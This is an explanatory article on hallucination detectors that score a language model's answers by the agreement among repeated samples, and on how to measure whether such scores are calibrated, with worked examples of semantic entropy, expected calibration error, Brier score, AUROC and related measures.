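# Calibration of hallucination detectors that compare a model's repeated answers

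## How repeated answers become a hallucination score

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they give a fluent answer that contains a false or fabricated claim. One family of hallucination detectors looks for such answers without consulting any outside source. The detector asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and treats disagreement as a sign that the model made the answer up. It then produces a score, usually between 0 and 1, which is easy to read as a probability. That reading is safe only if the detector is calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the answers that a calibrated detector rates as 30% likely to be hallucinations are hallucinations.

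These detectors work from the model's own text, so they need no database or answer key and can run while the system is in use. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) is aimed at companies in health care and finance, where models produce far more answers than people can check by hand.

### Why one question gets several answers

At each step of writing an answer, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. A sample is one complete answer to a given question, generated this way.

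In practice, repeated answers vary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers varied because the number of requests the server processes together changes the order of its arithmetic, which changes the rounding.

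Variation of that sort is mostly harmless, so a detector looks for variation in what the answers assert. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explained the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data mentions Messi many times puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread almost evenly over many words, so the model's choice is likely to be wrong and to differ next time. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

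Models hallucinate partly because of how developers train them. Developers first train a base model to predict text. It learns spelling well because spelling follows recurring patterns, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a well-fitted base model's error rate is roughly at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Developers then train the base model further to follow instructions or earn rewards, and most people use the resulting post-trained model. This second stage removes many errors, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may also preserve guessing, because most benchmarks give "I don't know"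 the same zero as a wrong answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, but this may not hold after further training, so the calibration of post-trained models needs to be considered separately.

Guessing produces scattered answers, but the detector has to infer guessing from scatter, which is less reliable. Some questions have more than one defensible answer. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) gives the example of the year of the Philadelphia Eagles' latest Super Bowl win as of 2023. The answer could be 2017 or 2018, since the game took place in February 2018 but closed the 2017 season. A model can also repeat one wrong answer every time, as it did for about 12% of the hallucinations in a pilot test reported in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination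 Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026).

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed their detector to catch confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and at other times G12D. Confabulation is a narrower category than hallucination, so a detector built for it can't be assumed to catch other kinds of errors.

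### From samples to a verdict

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, the best-known score of this family. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Computing it directly over a model's sentences overstates the model's uncertainty, because the same fact can be phrased in many ways. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three separate answers. Semantic entropy counts the two ways of saying Paris as one answer, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 and better describes a model that nearly always answers Paris.

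This kind of detector first samples several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten at temperature 1. They also sampled one at temperature 0.1, treated it as the model's best attempt, and marked that answer right or wrong.

The next step is to compare the answers' meanings. Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A second language model checks this. Kuhn and colleagues used a small one trained for the task, while Farquhar and colleagues settled on GPT-3.5 with a short prompt. The second model also needs the question as input, because "Paris" makes no claim on its own. "Queens, New York" entails "New York City" but not the reverse, so these two answers about Feynman's birthplace would go in separate groups even though they don't conflict.

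The detector then sorts the samples into semantic classes, groups that give the same answer in different words. It takes the samples one by one and compares each with one member of each existing class. A sample that matches joins that class, and one that matches nothing starts a new class. Sorting ten samples takes at most 45 comparisons.

The score is the entropy over classes:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

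where p(c) is the probability of class c. It is zero when all samples agree. The original version obtains p(c) by adding up the probabilities that the model assigned to the sentences in the class. Many commercial models do not reveal those, so Farquhar and colleagues proposed a discrete version in which p(c) is simply the share of samples that fall in the class. This is still a standard way to compute it, for instance in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026).

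Last, the detector compares the entropy score with a chosen threshold. It labels the answer a hallucination if the score is above the threshold and accepts the answer if the score is below it.

SelfCheckGPT, the other early method behind today's detectors, scores each sentence of a response separately, without grouping answers into classes. Manakul and colleagues took one main response, usually a paragraph, and drew 20 further samples. In one variant, they asked a language model whether each sample supports each sentence of the main response. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and a sentence's hallucination score is its average across the samples. This suits long answers, which can mix true and invented sentences.

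### One set of samples, several scores

Suppose the question is what year a small town's bridge opened. Of ten sampled answers, seven give 1931, two give 1934 and one gives 1928, so the semantic classes have sizes 7, 2 and 1.

The agreement rate is the share of samples in the same class as the answer being judged, which by default is the largest class. For 1931, the rate is 7/10, or 0.70.

Another score is the fraction of sample pairs that agree. Ten samples make 45 pairs. The class of seven contains 21 matching pairs, the class of two contains one, and the single 1928 contributes none, so the score is 22/45, or 0.49. Cherif (2026) uses a score of this type in *HalluScan*, a comparison of six detectors. It takes five samples per question and measures how much their claims overlap, rather than whether the answers match.

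The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Li and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, which would make it 1.16. Neither version has to stay below 1. With ten samples the largest possible value is ln 10, about 2.30 nats, when all ten disagree. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore divide by the logarithm of the number of answers, which gives 0.35, and subtract the result from 1 so that high values mean confidence, which gives 0.65.

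| Computed from classes of 7, 2 and 1 | Value | A high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate of the largest class | 0.70 | a sound answer |
| Mean pairwise agreement | 0.49 | a sound answer |
| Semantic entropy divided by ln 10 | 0.35 | a hallucination |
| One minus that | 0.65 | a sound answer |
| Share of samples that contradict "1931" | 0.30 | a hallucination |

Every number in the table lies between 0 and 1, but they cannot all be the probability of the same thing. A rule that rejects any answer with confidence below 0.5 would accept 1931 using the agreement rate but reject it using the pairwise score, even though both are computed from the same ten samples.

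The scores depend only on the sampled answers, not on when the bridge actually opened. Two models could both split 7, 2 and 1 on a thousand questions like this one and get the same scores, even if the first was right on 900 of them and the second on 400.

### A score for the question or a score for the answer

Semantic entropy is computed from the whole set of samples, so it is 0.80 whether the user saw 1931, 1934 or 1928. The agreement rate changes with the answer, from 0.70 for 1931 to 0.20 for 1934 and 0.10 for 1928. Lin and colleagues distinguish more generally between uncertainty, which depends only on the question, and confidence, which also depends on a particular answer. They object to the common practice of using uncertainty to predict whether a particular answer is right, and in their experiments confidence was the more reliable predictor.

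The difference matters to anyone who wants a probability. The bridge opened in one year, so at most one of the three answers is right, and their probabilities of being right cannot add up to more than 1. The agreement rates of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 add up to exactly 1, but the rescaled entropy score gives each answer 0.65, for a total of 1.95. The entropy score therefore cannot be the probability that whichever answer the user saw is correct. At best it could track something about the question, such as how often the model's usual answer to similar questions is right, but then one has to decide in advance which answer counts as the usual one.

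### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

The probability that an answer is a hallucination equals one minus the probability that it is right only if every answer is one or the other. A reply of "I don't know" is neither. Suppose a model, over many similar questions, is right 60% of the time, hallucinates 30% of the time and declines to answer 10% of the time. Subtracting 0.60 from 1 gives a hallucination rate of 40%, which is too high by a third. The gap is wider for a detector of confabulations, because some wrong answers are not arbitrary and so don't count as confabulations.

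Verdict confidence is the stated probability that the detector's verdict, hallucinated or not, is right. It depends on the threshold as well as on the answer. If an answer has a 30% probability of being a hallucination, a detector with a 50% threshold passes it with a verdict confidence of 70%. A hospital might prefer to flag anything above 20%, in which case the same answer gets the verdict "hallucinated" with a verdict confidence of 30%. That is reasonable if missing an error is much worse than making a needless check, but a user who sees "hallucination detected" is unlikely to guess that the verdict is probably wrong.

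In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) design a detector around its false alarm rate, the chance of flagging a prompt that the model handles correctly. Even when this rate is only 10%, most flags can still be wrong. For example, a detector with that rate might check 1,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinations. If it catches 60 of the hallucinations and flags 90 of the 900 good answers, only 60 of its 150 flags, or 40%, are correct.

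An experiment by Kalai and colleagues (2026) makes it possible to estimate how often an answer is right when repeated answers agree. They tested a very simple detector on 4,326 factual questions. The model answers twice, the same model judges whether the two answers are consistent, and the system withholds the answer if they are not. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell from 71% of the questions to 61%. Wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%, based on the reported scores that include a penalty for errors. So roughly two thirds of the withheld answers were wrong, and 87% of the answers that passed were right. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation makes only about 63% of the passed answers right. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 fall in between. How often an answer was right when both answers agreed therefore depended heavily on the model.

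### Ranking well is not calibration

Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster, a comparison that goes back to the statistician Dawid. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. One can test an agreement rate the same way, by collecting many answers that scored 0.70 and counting how many are right.

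Discrimination is how well a score ranks wrong answers above right ones as likely hallucinations. Most studies of detectors report it, usually as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Farquhar and colleagues describe AUROC as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has received more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect detector gets 1, and an uninformative one gets 0.5. The direction of a score also needs checking, because in Cherif's tests on small models, three of six detectors gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones.

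Discrimination depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Squaring every agreement rate turns 0.70 into 0.49 and 0.90 into 0.81, but it leaves the order of the answers, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. If 0.70 was the right probability, though, 0.49 is much too low. So a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still give useless probabilities. For this reason, Lin and colleagues evaluated how well their scores rank answers and left overconfidence to a later adjustment.

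Both tests require a way to decide which answers were right. Most experiments use datasets that include a reference answer for each question, which is treated as correct, and use a text rule or another model to check whether the answer being scored matches it. Mistakes in this check make the test results less accurate. For example, if the reference answer for the year of the Eagles' Super Bowl is 2018 and the model answers 2017, a defensible answer is counted as an error.

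## Measures of calibration and what each can show

Let c be the stated probability that an answer is right, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is not. A detector is perfectly calibrated if

P(y = 1 | c) = c

for every value of c that it gives. A single answer can't confirm or refute this. If the detector gives an answer 0.7, the gap between score and outcome is 0.3 when the answer is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, but never zero. Any test of calibration therefore has to combine many answers. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes 82 ways of measuring it.

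Suppose a detector has scored 1,000 answers, and people have then checked them all. The detector gave only three different scores:

| Stated probability of being right | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 100 | 50% |

In total, 680 answers are right. The detector is overconfident about the answers it scores 0.9 or 0.7 and underconfident about those it scores 0.4.

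### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. In the example, the points for 0.9 and 0.7 lie below it and the point for 0.4 lies above. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the idea to tables that meteorologists made for rain forecasts around 1920.

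Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in group b − average score in group b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. All three groups are off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.10. The absolute value removes the direction of the error, which is one reason to publish the diagram as well.

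Both the diagram and ECE average over all answers with the same score. If a detector gives a score of 0.7 to medical answers that are right half the time and to an equal number of geography answers that are right 90% of the time, the point for 0.7 lies exactly on the diagonal. Lane describes a variant, the grouping diagram, that splits the questions behind each point into two groups whose accuracy differs as much as possible.

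### How bins and sample size distort ECE

Scores computed from sentence probabilities can take any value, so few answers share the same one. Researchers sort such scores into bins, often 10 to 20, and compare averages within each bin. The bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of answers.

Binning can hide calibration errors. Suppose one bin covers all scores below 0.8, so it contains both the 0.7 and the 0.4 answers. The average score in that bin is 0.58 and 56% of its answers are right, a gap of 0.02. The ECE drops from 0.10 to 0.06 although no score has changed, because overconfidence at 0.7 cancels underconfidence at 0.4. *Calibrate* (2022) gives an example in which going from 8 to 10 bins markedly changed the reliability diagram of a classifier trained on breast cancer data. A tiny change in one score can also move it across a bin edge and make the ECE jump.

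This problem mostly doesn't arise with agreement rates. With ten samples, the agreement rate of the largest class can only be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Błasiok and Nakkiran consider it reasonable to give each value its own bin when a forecaster uses only a few values, as with Finnish rain forecasts in steps of 10%. Ten equal-width bins may not separate all the values, however. In *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022), each bin includes its lower edge and the last one also includes 1, so the last bin would mix answers on which nine samples agreed with answers on which all ten did.

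Small tests inflate ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated detector will rarely be right on exactly 70% of the answers it scores 0.7, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. If the detector in the example were perfectly calibrated, its average ECE would still be about 0.02 on a test of 1,000 answers with the same mix of scores. On a test of 50 answers it would be about 0.08, so a measured ECE of 0.10 on a test that small would be weak evidence of miscalibration.

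Simulation can show how large this effect is for a given test. The simulation draws new sets of scores from the observed ones, labels each answer right or wrong at random as though the stated probabilities were true, and computes the ECE of each set. The share of simulated values at least as large as the measured one is a p-value for the hypothesis of perfect calibration. Lane warns against treating this p-value as a pass-or-fail test, because with enough data any real detector will fail.

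With more bins, errors have less room to cancel, but each bin holds fewer answers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026), which also corrects ECE for faulty labels, derives a bound on the combined error, assuming that miscalibration changes smoothly with the score. The bound is smallest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers. The bound then shrinks only with that cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many answers. Estimating the agreement rate from a few samples adds another error, which a held-out variant of ECE is meant to address.

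### Smoothing instead of binning

A different problem with computing ECE exactly, without bins, is that a tiny change in the scores can change the result greatly. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.5 to 100 answers, 50 of which are right. Its ECE is 0. If the right answers instead score 0.501 and the wrong ones 0.499, the scores separate right from wrong perfectly, but the ECE rises to about 0.5, because every answer at 0.501 is right and every answer at 0.499 is wrong.

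Błasiok and Nakkiran designed SmoothECE to avoid such jumps. Each answer counts not only at its own score but also, with less weight, at nearby scores:

SmoothECE = ∫ |(1/N) Σ K(t, cᵢ)(yᵢ − cᵢ)| dt

Here t ranges from 0 to 1, and K is a bell curve that gives the most weight to answers whose score cᵢ is close to t. Błasiok and Nakkiran set the curve's width to the one value that equals the resulting SmoothECE, so a badly calibrated detector gets more smoothing than a well-calibrated one.

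SmoothECE provably lies between d/2 and 2√d, where d, the distance from calibration, is the smallest average change to the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated. For the scores 0.501 and 0.499, d is at most 0.001, so SmoothECE can't exceed about 0.06.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses SmoothECE with the width fixed at 0.05 to make its results easier to compare with older ones from bins of that width. Fixing the width slightly weakens the guarantee. For instance, a SmoothECE of 0.03 is compatible with a distance from calibration of up to 0.08.

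The choice between binning and smoothing may matter less than the theory suggests. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) compared binned ECE with another smoothed version on image classifiers and found that the two gave similar values. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* proposes plotting the cumulative differences between predictions and outcomes, which requires neither bins nor a smoothing width.

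Smoothing doesn't fix every weakness of ECE. As *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out, SmoothECE also indicates good calibration for a model that always predicts the average.

### The Brier score and log loss

Suppose another detector gives all 1,000 answers in the example the same score, 0.68. Since 680 of them are right, its ECE is 0. Anyone choosing by ECE alone would prefer this detector to the one with three scores, whose ECE is 0.10, even though a constant score can't help a user decide which answers to check.

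The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared gap between score and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. The three-score detector gets 0.212 and the constant one 0.218, so the useful detector wins. (Some older papers add up the squares for both outcomes, which doubles these figures.) If many answers share each score, the Brier score splits into three parts:

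Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared distance between each group's score and its share of right answers, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's share of right answers and the overall share, 0.68. It is high when the detector sorts answers into groups that differ widely in their share of right answers. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers and is 0.68 × 0.32 here.

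| | Three scores | Constant 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.010 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.016 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| Brier score | 0.212 | 0.218 |

The three-score detector has the better Brier score only because its resolution outweighs its miscalibration. If each score were off by 0.15 instead of 0.10, in the same directions, the constant detector would have the better Brier score. If the scores were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, with the answers in the same groups, the three-score detector's Brier score would fall to 0.202 and its ECE to 0. A Brier score alone therefore can't show whether a detector's scores need rescaling or carry little information.

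*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues for diagrams that show sharpness, another name for resolution, alongside calibration error. Two recalibration methods were much harder to compare in plots of SmoothECE that left out sharpness. The three-part split of the Brier score suits agreement rates well because they take few values. When every score is different, each group contains a single answer, and the reliability term equals the Brier score.

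Log loss also compares each score with its outcome:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)]

On log loss, the three-score detector gets 0.624 and the constant one 0.627, nearly a tie. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule, so stating the true probabilities gives the best expected result. But its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score's penalty for a single answer is at most 1. An agreement rate of 1.0 for a wrong answer makes log loss infinite, and unanimous wrong answers do occur. Capping scores at 0.99 reduces the penalty to 4.6, while capping them at 0.999 reduces it to 6.9, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice. Lane notes that faulty labels cause the same problem, because a confident right answer that the dataset marks as wrong incurs the full penalty.

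### AUROC and risk-coverage curves

AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. The example has 680 × 320 = 217,600 such pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 106,000 of them, and 71,600 are ties, so the AUROC is (106,000 + 35,800) / 217,600, or about 0.65. The constant detector produces only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

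AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC is no evidence that the scores can be read as probabilities. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) observes that earlier work on semantic uncertainty nevertheless focused on discrimination and neglected calibration.

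A score can also reach a high AUROC by reflecting only how difficult each question is. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of random difficulty with ten answers each. A score based only on difficulty, and so the same for all ten answers, reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. Semantic entropy also gives each question a single score, so a high AUROC doesn't show that it can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

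Risk-coverage curves are closer to how people use detectors. Coverage is the share of answers that the detector passes, and risk is the share of those that are hallucinations. If every wrong answer in the example counts as a hallucination, passing only the answers scored 0.9 gives a coverage of 50% and a risk of 20%. Also passing those scored 0.7 gives 80% coverage and 27.5% risk, and passing everything gives 100% and 32%. This curve, too, depends only on the order of the scores. But it shows that no threshold brings the risk down to 15%, although a score of 0.9 suggests a risk of 10%.

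Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found this limit in practice. On trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.88 for four small models. One of them, Qwen3-4B, had an AUROC of 0.84, but many of its right and wrong answers had an entropy of zero, so no threshold could separate them. On biomedical questions with Ministral 8B, the entropy-based detectors could not bring the risk below 15% without withholding nearly every answer.

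Phillips and colleagues therefore use target calibration error. They choose a target risk, such as 10%, find the threshold that achieves it on one set of labelled answers, and then record the actual risk on another set. The error is the gap between target and actual risk, which they average over targets from 5% to 30%. This measure tests whether users would get the risk level they chose, and it works for scores on any scale, but it does not test whether a particular answer's stated probability is right. If the detector withholds every answer, they use the model's overall hallucination rate as the risk, which they acknowledge is lenient.

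### Rank-calibration for scores without a probability scale

ECE and the Brier score don't suit semantic entropy, which is not a probability even when rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed rank-calibration, a weaker requirement that such scores can meet. A score is rank-calibrated if answers with higher uncertainty are less correct on average.

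The rank-calibration error (RCE) measures departures from this. Let r(u) be the average correctness of answers with uncertainty u. For each answer, the RCE compares the share of answers whose uncertainty is no higher with the share whose r(u) is at least as high. Under rank-calibration the two shares are equal, so an answer among the 10% least uncertain should also be among the 10% with the highest expected correctness. The RCE is the average absolute difference between the two shares.

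The three-score detector has an ECE of 0.10 but an RCE of 0, because its more confident groups are right more often. Huang and colleagues prove that if answers are either right or wrong and a score's RCE is 0, exactly one decreasing function turns the score into a calibrated probability. RCE therefore measures whether the score could be calibrated by rescaling it without changing the order, while ECE measures whether it is already calibrated. The two measures can differ widely, because for any pair of values above 0 and up to 0.5, some score has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE.

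RCE also works with graded correctness, such as how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer. Most other measures need a cutoff that turns this overlap into right or wrong, and the choice of cutoff can change how methods rank. In tests with GPT-3.5, scoring answers by the probability the model had given their text had the lowest AUROC of the methods compared when the cutoff was below 0.2 and the highest when it was above 0.8. Graded correctness is useful for long texts, and *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) applies RCE to machine-written radiology reports.

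Even without a cutoff, RCE depends on the correctness rule. With Llama-2-chat on a reading-comprehension dataset, the RCE of semantic entropy was 0.098 under one text-similarity rule and 0.274 under another, at the same sampling temperature. Across all tests of that model, it ranged from 0.027 to 0.274. These are early models, but the dependence on the rule is a property of the measure.

Ties cause a further problem for detectors that use few samples. To estimate RCE, Huang and colleagues sort answers into bins of equal size and compare the bins. If half the answers have an entropy of zero, five of ten bins have identical uncertainty, but their shares of right answers will still differ by chance. Under the published formula, these chance differences alone can add about 0.11 to the RCE. Huang and colleagues say they have not thoroughly analysed the statistical behaviour of their estimate,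 so small differences in RCE deserve caution.

### How errors in opposite verdicts cancel

The measures so far apply to the probability that an answer is right or hallucinated. A detector's confidence in its verdict can look calibrated even when that probability is not.

Suppose a detector gives 1,000 answers a hallucination probability of 0.2, and 300 of them are hallucinations. It gives another 1,000 answers a probability of 0.8, and 900 of those are hallucinations. Both probabilities are too low by 0.1, so the expected calibration error (ECE) of the hallucination probability is 0.10.

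With a threshold of 0.5, the detector passes the answers scored 0.2 and flags those scored 0.8. Every verdict has a confidence of 0.8. The detector correctly judges 700 of the passed answers and 900 of the flagged ones, so 1,600 of its 2,000 verdicts (80%) are correct. A reliability diagram of verdict confidence therefore has a single point, on the diagonal, and the ECE is 0.

The cancellation hurts people who rely on passed answers, because they expect a hallucination in 20% of cases and get one in 30%. Flags are correct more often than their stated confidence implies. The most common calibration test for ordinary classifiers has the same weakness, as it uses only the class with the highest probability. Lane notes that testing each class separately prevents errors in different classes from cancelling. Studies of hallucination detectors should also report flagged and passed answers separately,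 with the number of answers in each group.

### Does confidence survive rewording?

A confidence score can be calibrated on average and still change when someone phrases the same request differently. Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of estimating confidence on eleven language models, using 1,000 test questions from each of four question-answering datasets. They kept each question fixed and worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The models always chose the most likely token, so any variation came from the wording.

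Their robustness measure is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across wordings. Sensitivity, measured on ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7, is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Stability is high when answers with the same meaning get similar confidence. GPT-4o labeled which answers were right and which meant the same.

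Results for five of the methods on PopQA, a dataset of factual questions, averaged over the models, illustrate how little the measures agree:

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model states its confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| The model judges whether its answer is true | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Score from the model's attention patterns | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
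| Classifier on the model's internal state after the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state after the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

Stated confidence barely changed when the wording did, but it was badly miscalibrated. The attention score had an excellent ECE but discriminated poorly, much like the constant 0.68. One classifier was given only the question, so its score couldn't depend on the answer, yet it had the best average rank of the ten methods across all measures and datasets. In general, robustness and stability were high and sensitivity was low.

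Xia and colleagues calculated these high robustness figures only from wordings that left the meaning of the answer unchanged. Those were 88% of the wordings on TriviaQA but only 64% on PopQA. On PopQA, then, a trivial change of instruction produced a different answer in about a third of cases, and robustness doesn't measure what happened to the confidence in those cases. The wording of the request for confidence mattered more than the wording of the question's instruction. Varying the request lowered the robustness of stated confidence from 0.99 to 0.91 on average.

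Xia and colleagues left out detectors that compare repeated answers, because their measures also rely on comparing several answers. Their results therefore don't show how agreement rates respond to rewording. They point out that such detectors can also be insensitive. For instance, two conflicting answers that appear equally often among the samples get the same confidence.

### What each measure needs, detects and misses

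In this table, "labels" means a judgement for each answer of whether it is right.

| Measure | Needs | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram | Probabilities, labels, many answers per score | Where scores are too high or too low | Differences between kinds of question with the same score |
| Binned ECE | Probabilities, labels, a choice of bins | Average size of the miscalibration | Its direction, opposite errors within a bin, the uselessness of a constant score |
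| SmoothECE | Probabilities, labels, a smoothing width | Average miscalibration, without jumps at bin edges | Its direction, the uselessness of a constant score |
| Brier score | Probabilities, labels | Miscalibration and poor resolution combined | Which of the two is to blame, unless split into parts |
| Log loss | Probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, labels | The same, with heavy penalties for confident errors | Which of the two is to blame; a few faulty labels can dominate it |
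| AUROC | Any score, labels | How well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones | Whether the score is a probability, whether it responds to the answer or only to the question |
| Risk-coverage curve | Any score, labels | Hallucination rate among passed answers at each level of coverage | Whether stated probabilities are right |
| Target calibration error | Any score, separate labelled sets for tuning and testing | Whether a tuned threshold delivers the promised hallucination rate | Whether the probability stated for an answer is right |
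| Rank-calibration error | Any score, labels or graded correctness | Whether correctness falls as uncertainty rises | Whether the score is a probability |
| ECE of verdict confidence, flagged and passed separately | Hallucination probabilities, a threshold, labels | Whether each kind of verdict is as reliable as stated | Opposite errors within a bin |
| Robustness | Several wordings of the instruction, no labels | Confidence that changes when only the wording does | Whether the confidence is right |
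| Stability | Several sampled answers, no labels | Confidence that differs between answers with the same meaning | Whether the confidence is right |
| Sensitivity | Several sampled answers, no labels | Confidence that ignores what the answer says | Whether the confidence is right |

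## Theory and tests of estimating agreement from few samples

An agreement rate from ten samples estimates how often the model would give the same answer if someone kept asking. The estimate is noisy, and it is too high on average because the detector uses the share of whichever answer appears most often in the sample. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. Ten samples split 5 to 5 in only about a quarter of cases. In the rest, one answer is more common by chance. Across all cases, the larger share averages 62%, although the model gives each answer 50% of the time.

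The table gives the average share of the largest class when a model has only two answers to a question.

| Samples | True split 50/50 | True split 60/40 | True split 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 70% | 75% |
| 10 | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| 25 | 58% | 62% | 70% |
| 50 | 56% | 60% | 70% |

The bias is largest when the top two answers are close, which is when a user most needs to know that the model is undecided. With five samples, an even split and a 60/40 split produce almost the same measured agreement on average.

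The bias arises because the detector uses the same samples to choose the answer and to measure its support. A detector can avoid this bias by counting how many samples match an answer that the model generated separately.

### What unanimous samples show

If a model gives its main answer 80% of the time, five samples will all match that answer in 33% of draws (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and ten samples will all match it in 11%. These draws have an agreement rate of 1.0 and a semantic entropy of zero, the same as draws from a model that always gives the same answer.

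Suppose a model gives the same answer 80% of the time on half of a detector's questions, and every time on the other half. About a quarter of the unanimous five-sample draws then come from the 80% questions. With ten samples, the share falls to about a tenth.

Five matching answers can't rule out, at the usual 5% significance level, that the model gives this answer only 55% of the time. Ten matching answers raise that limit to 74%. To show that the model gives its main answer at least 95% of the time, a detector would need 59 samples, all matching.

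### Same-sample and held-out estimates

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, worked out what agreement rates estimate and how fast the error shrinks. They call their framework Sem-ECE. Its target is the true probability of the model's most common answer:

c* = max π(k)

where π(k) is the probability that the model's answer falls in semantic class k. It measures agreement only, so c* can be 1 for a question that the model always gets wrong.

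The same-sample estimate is the ordinary agreement rate from n samples. Its average is never below c*, for the reason given above. Wang and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

The held-out estimate takes the most common answer in one set of n samples and measures how often that answer appears in a separate set of m samples. Because the second set plays no part in the selection, this frequency equals, on average, the model's probability of giving the selected answer. But the selected answer is sometimes not the model's most common one, and its probability is then below c*. The held-out estimate is therefore too low on average as an estimate of c*.

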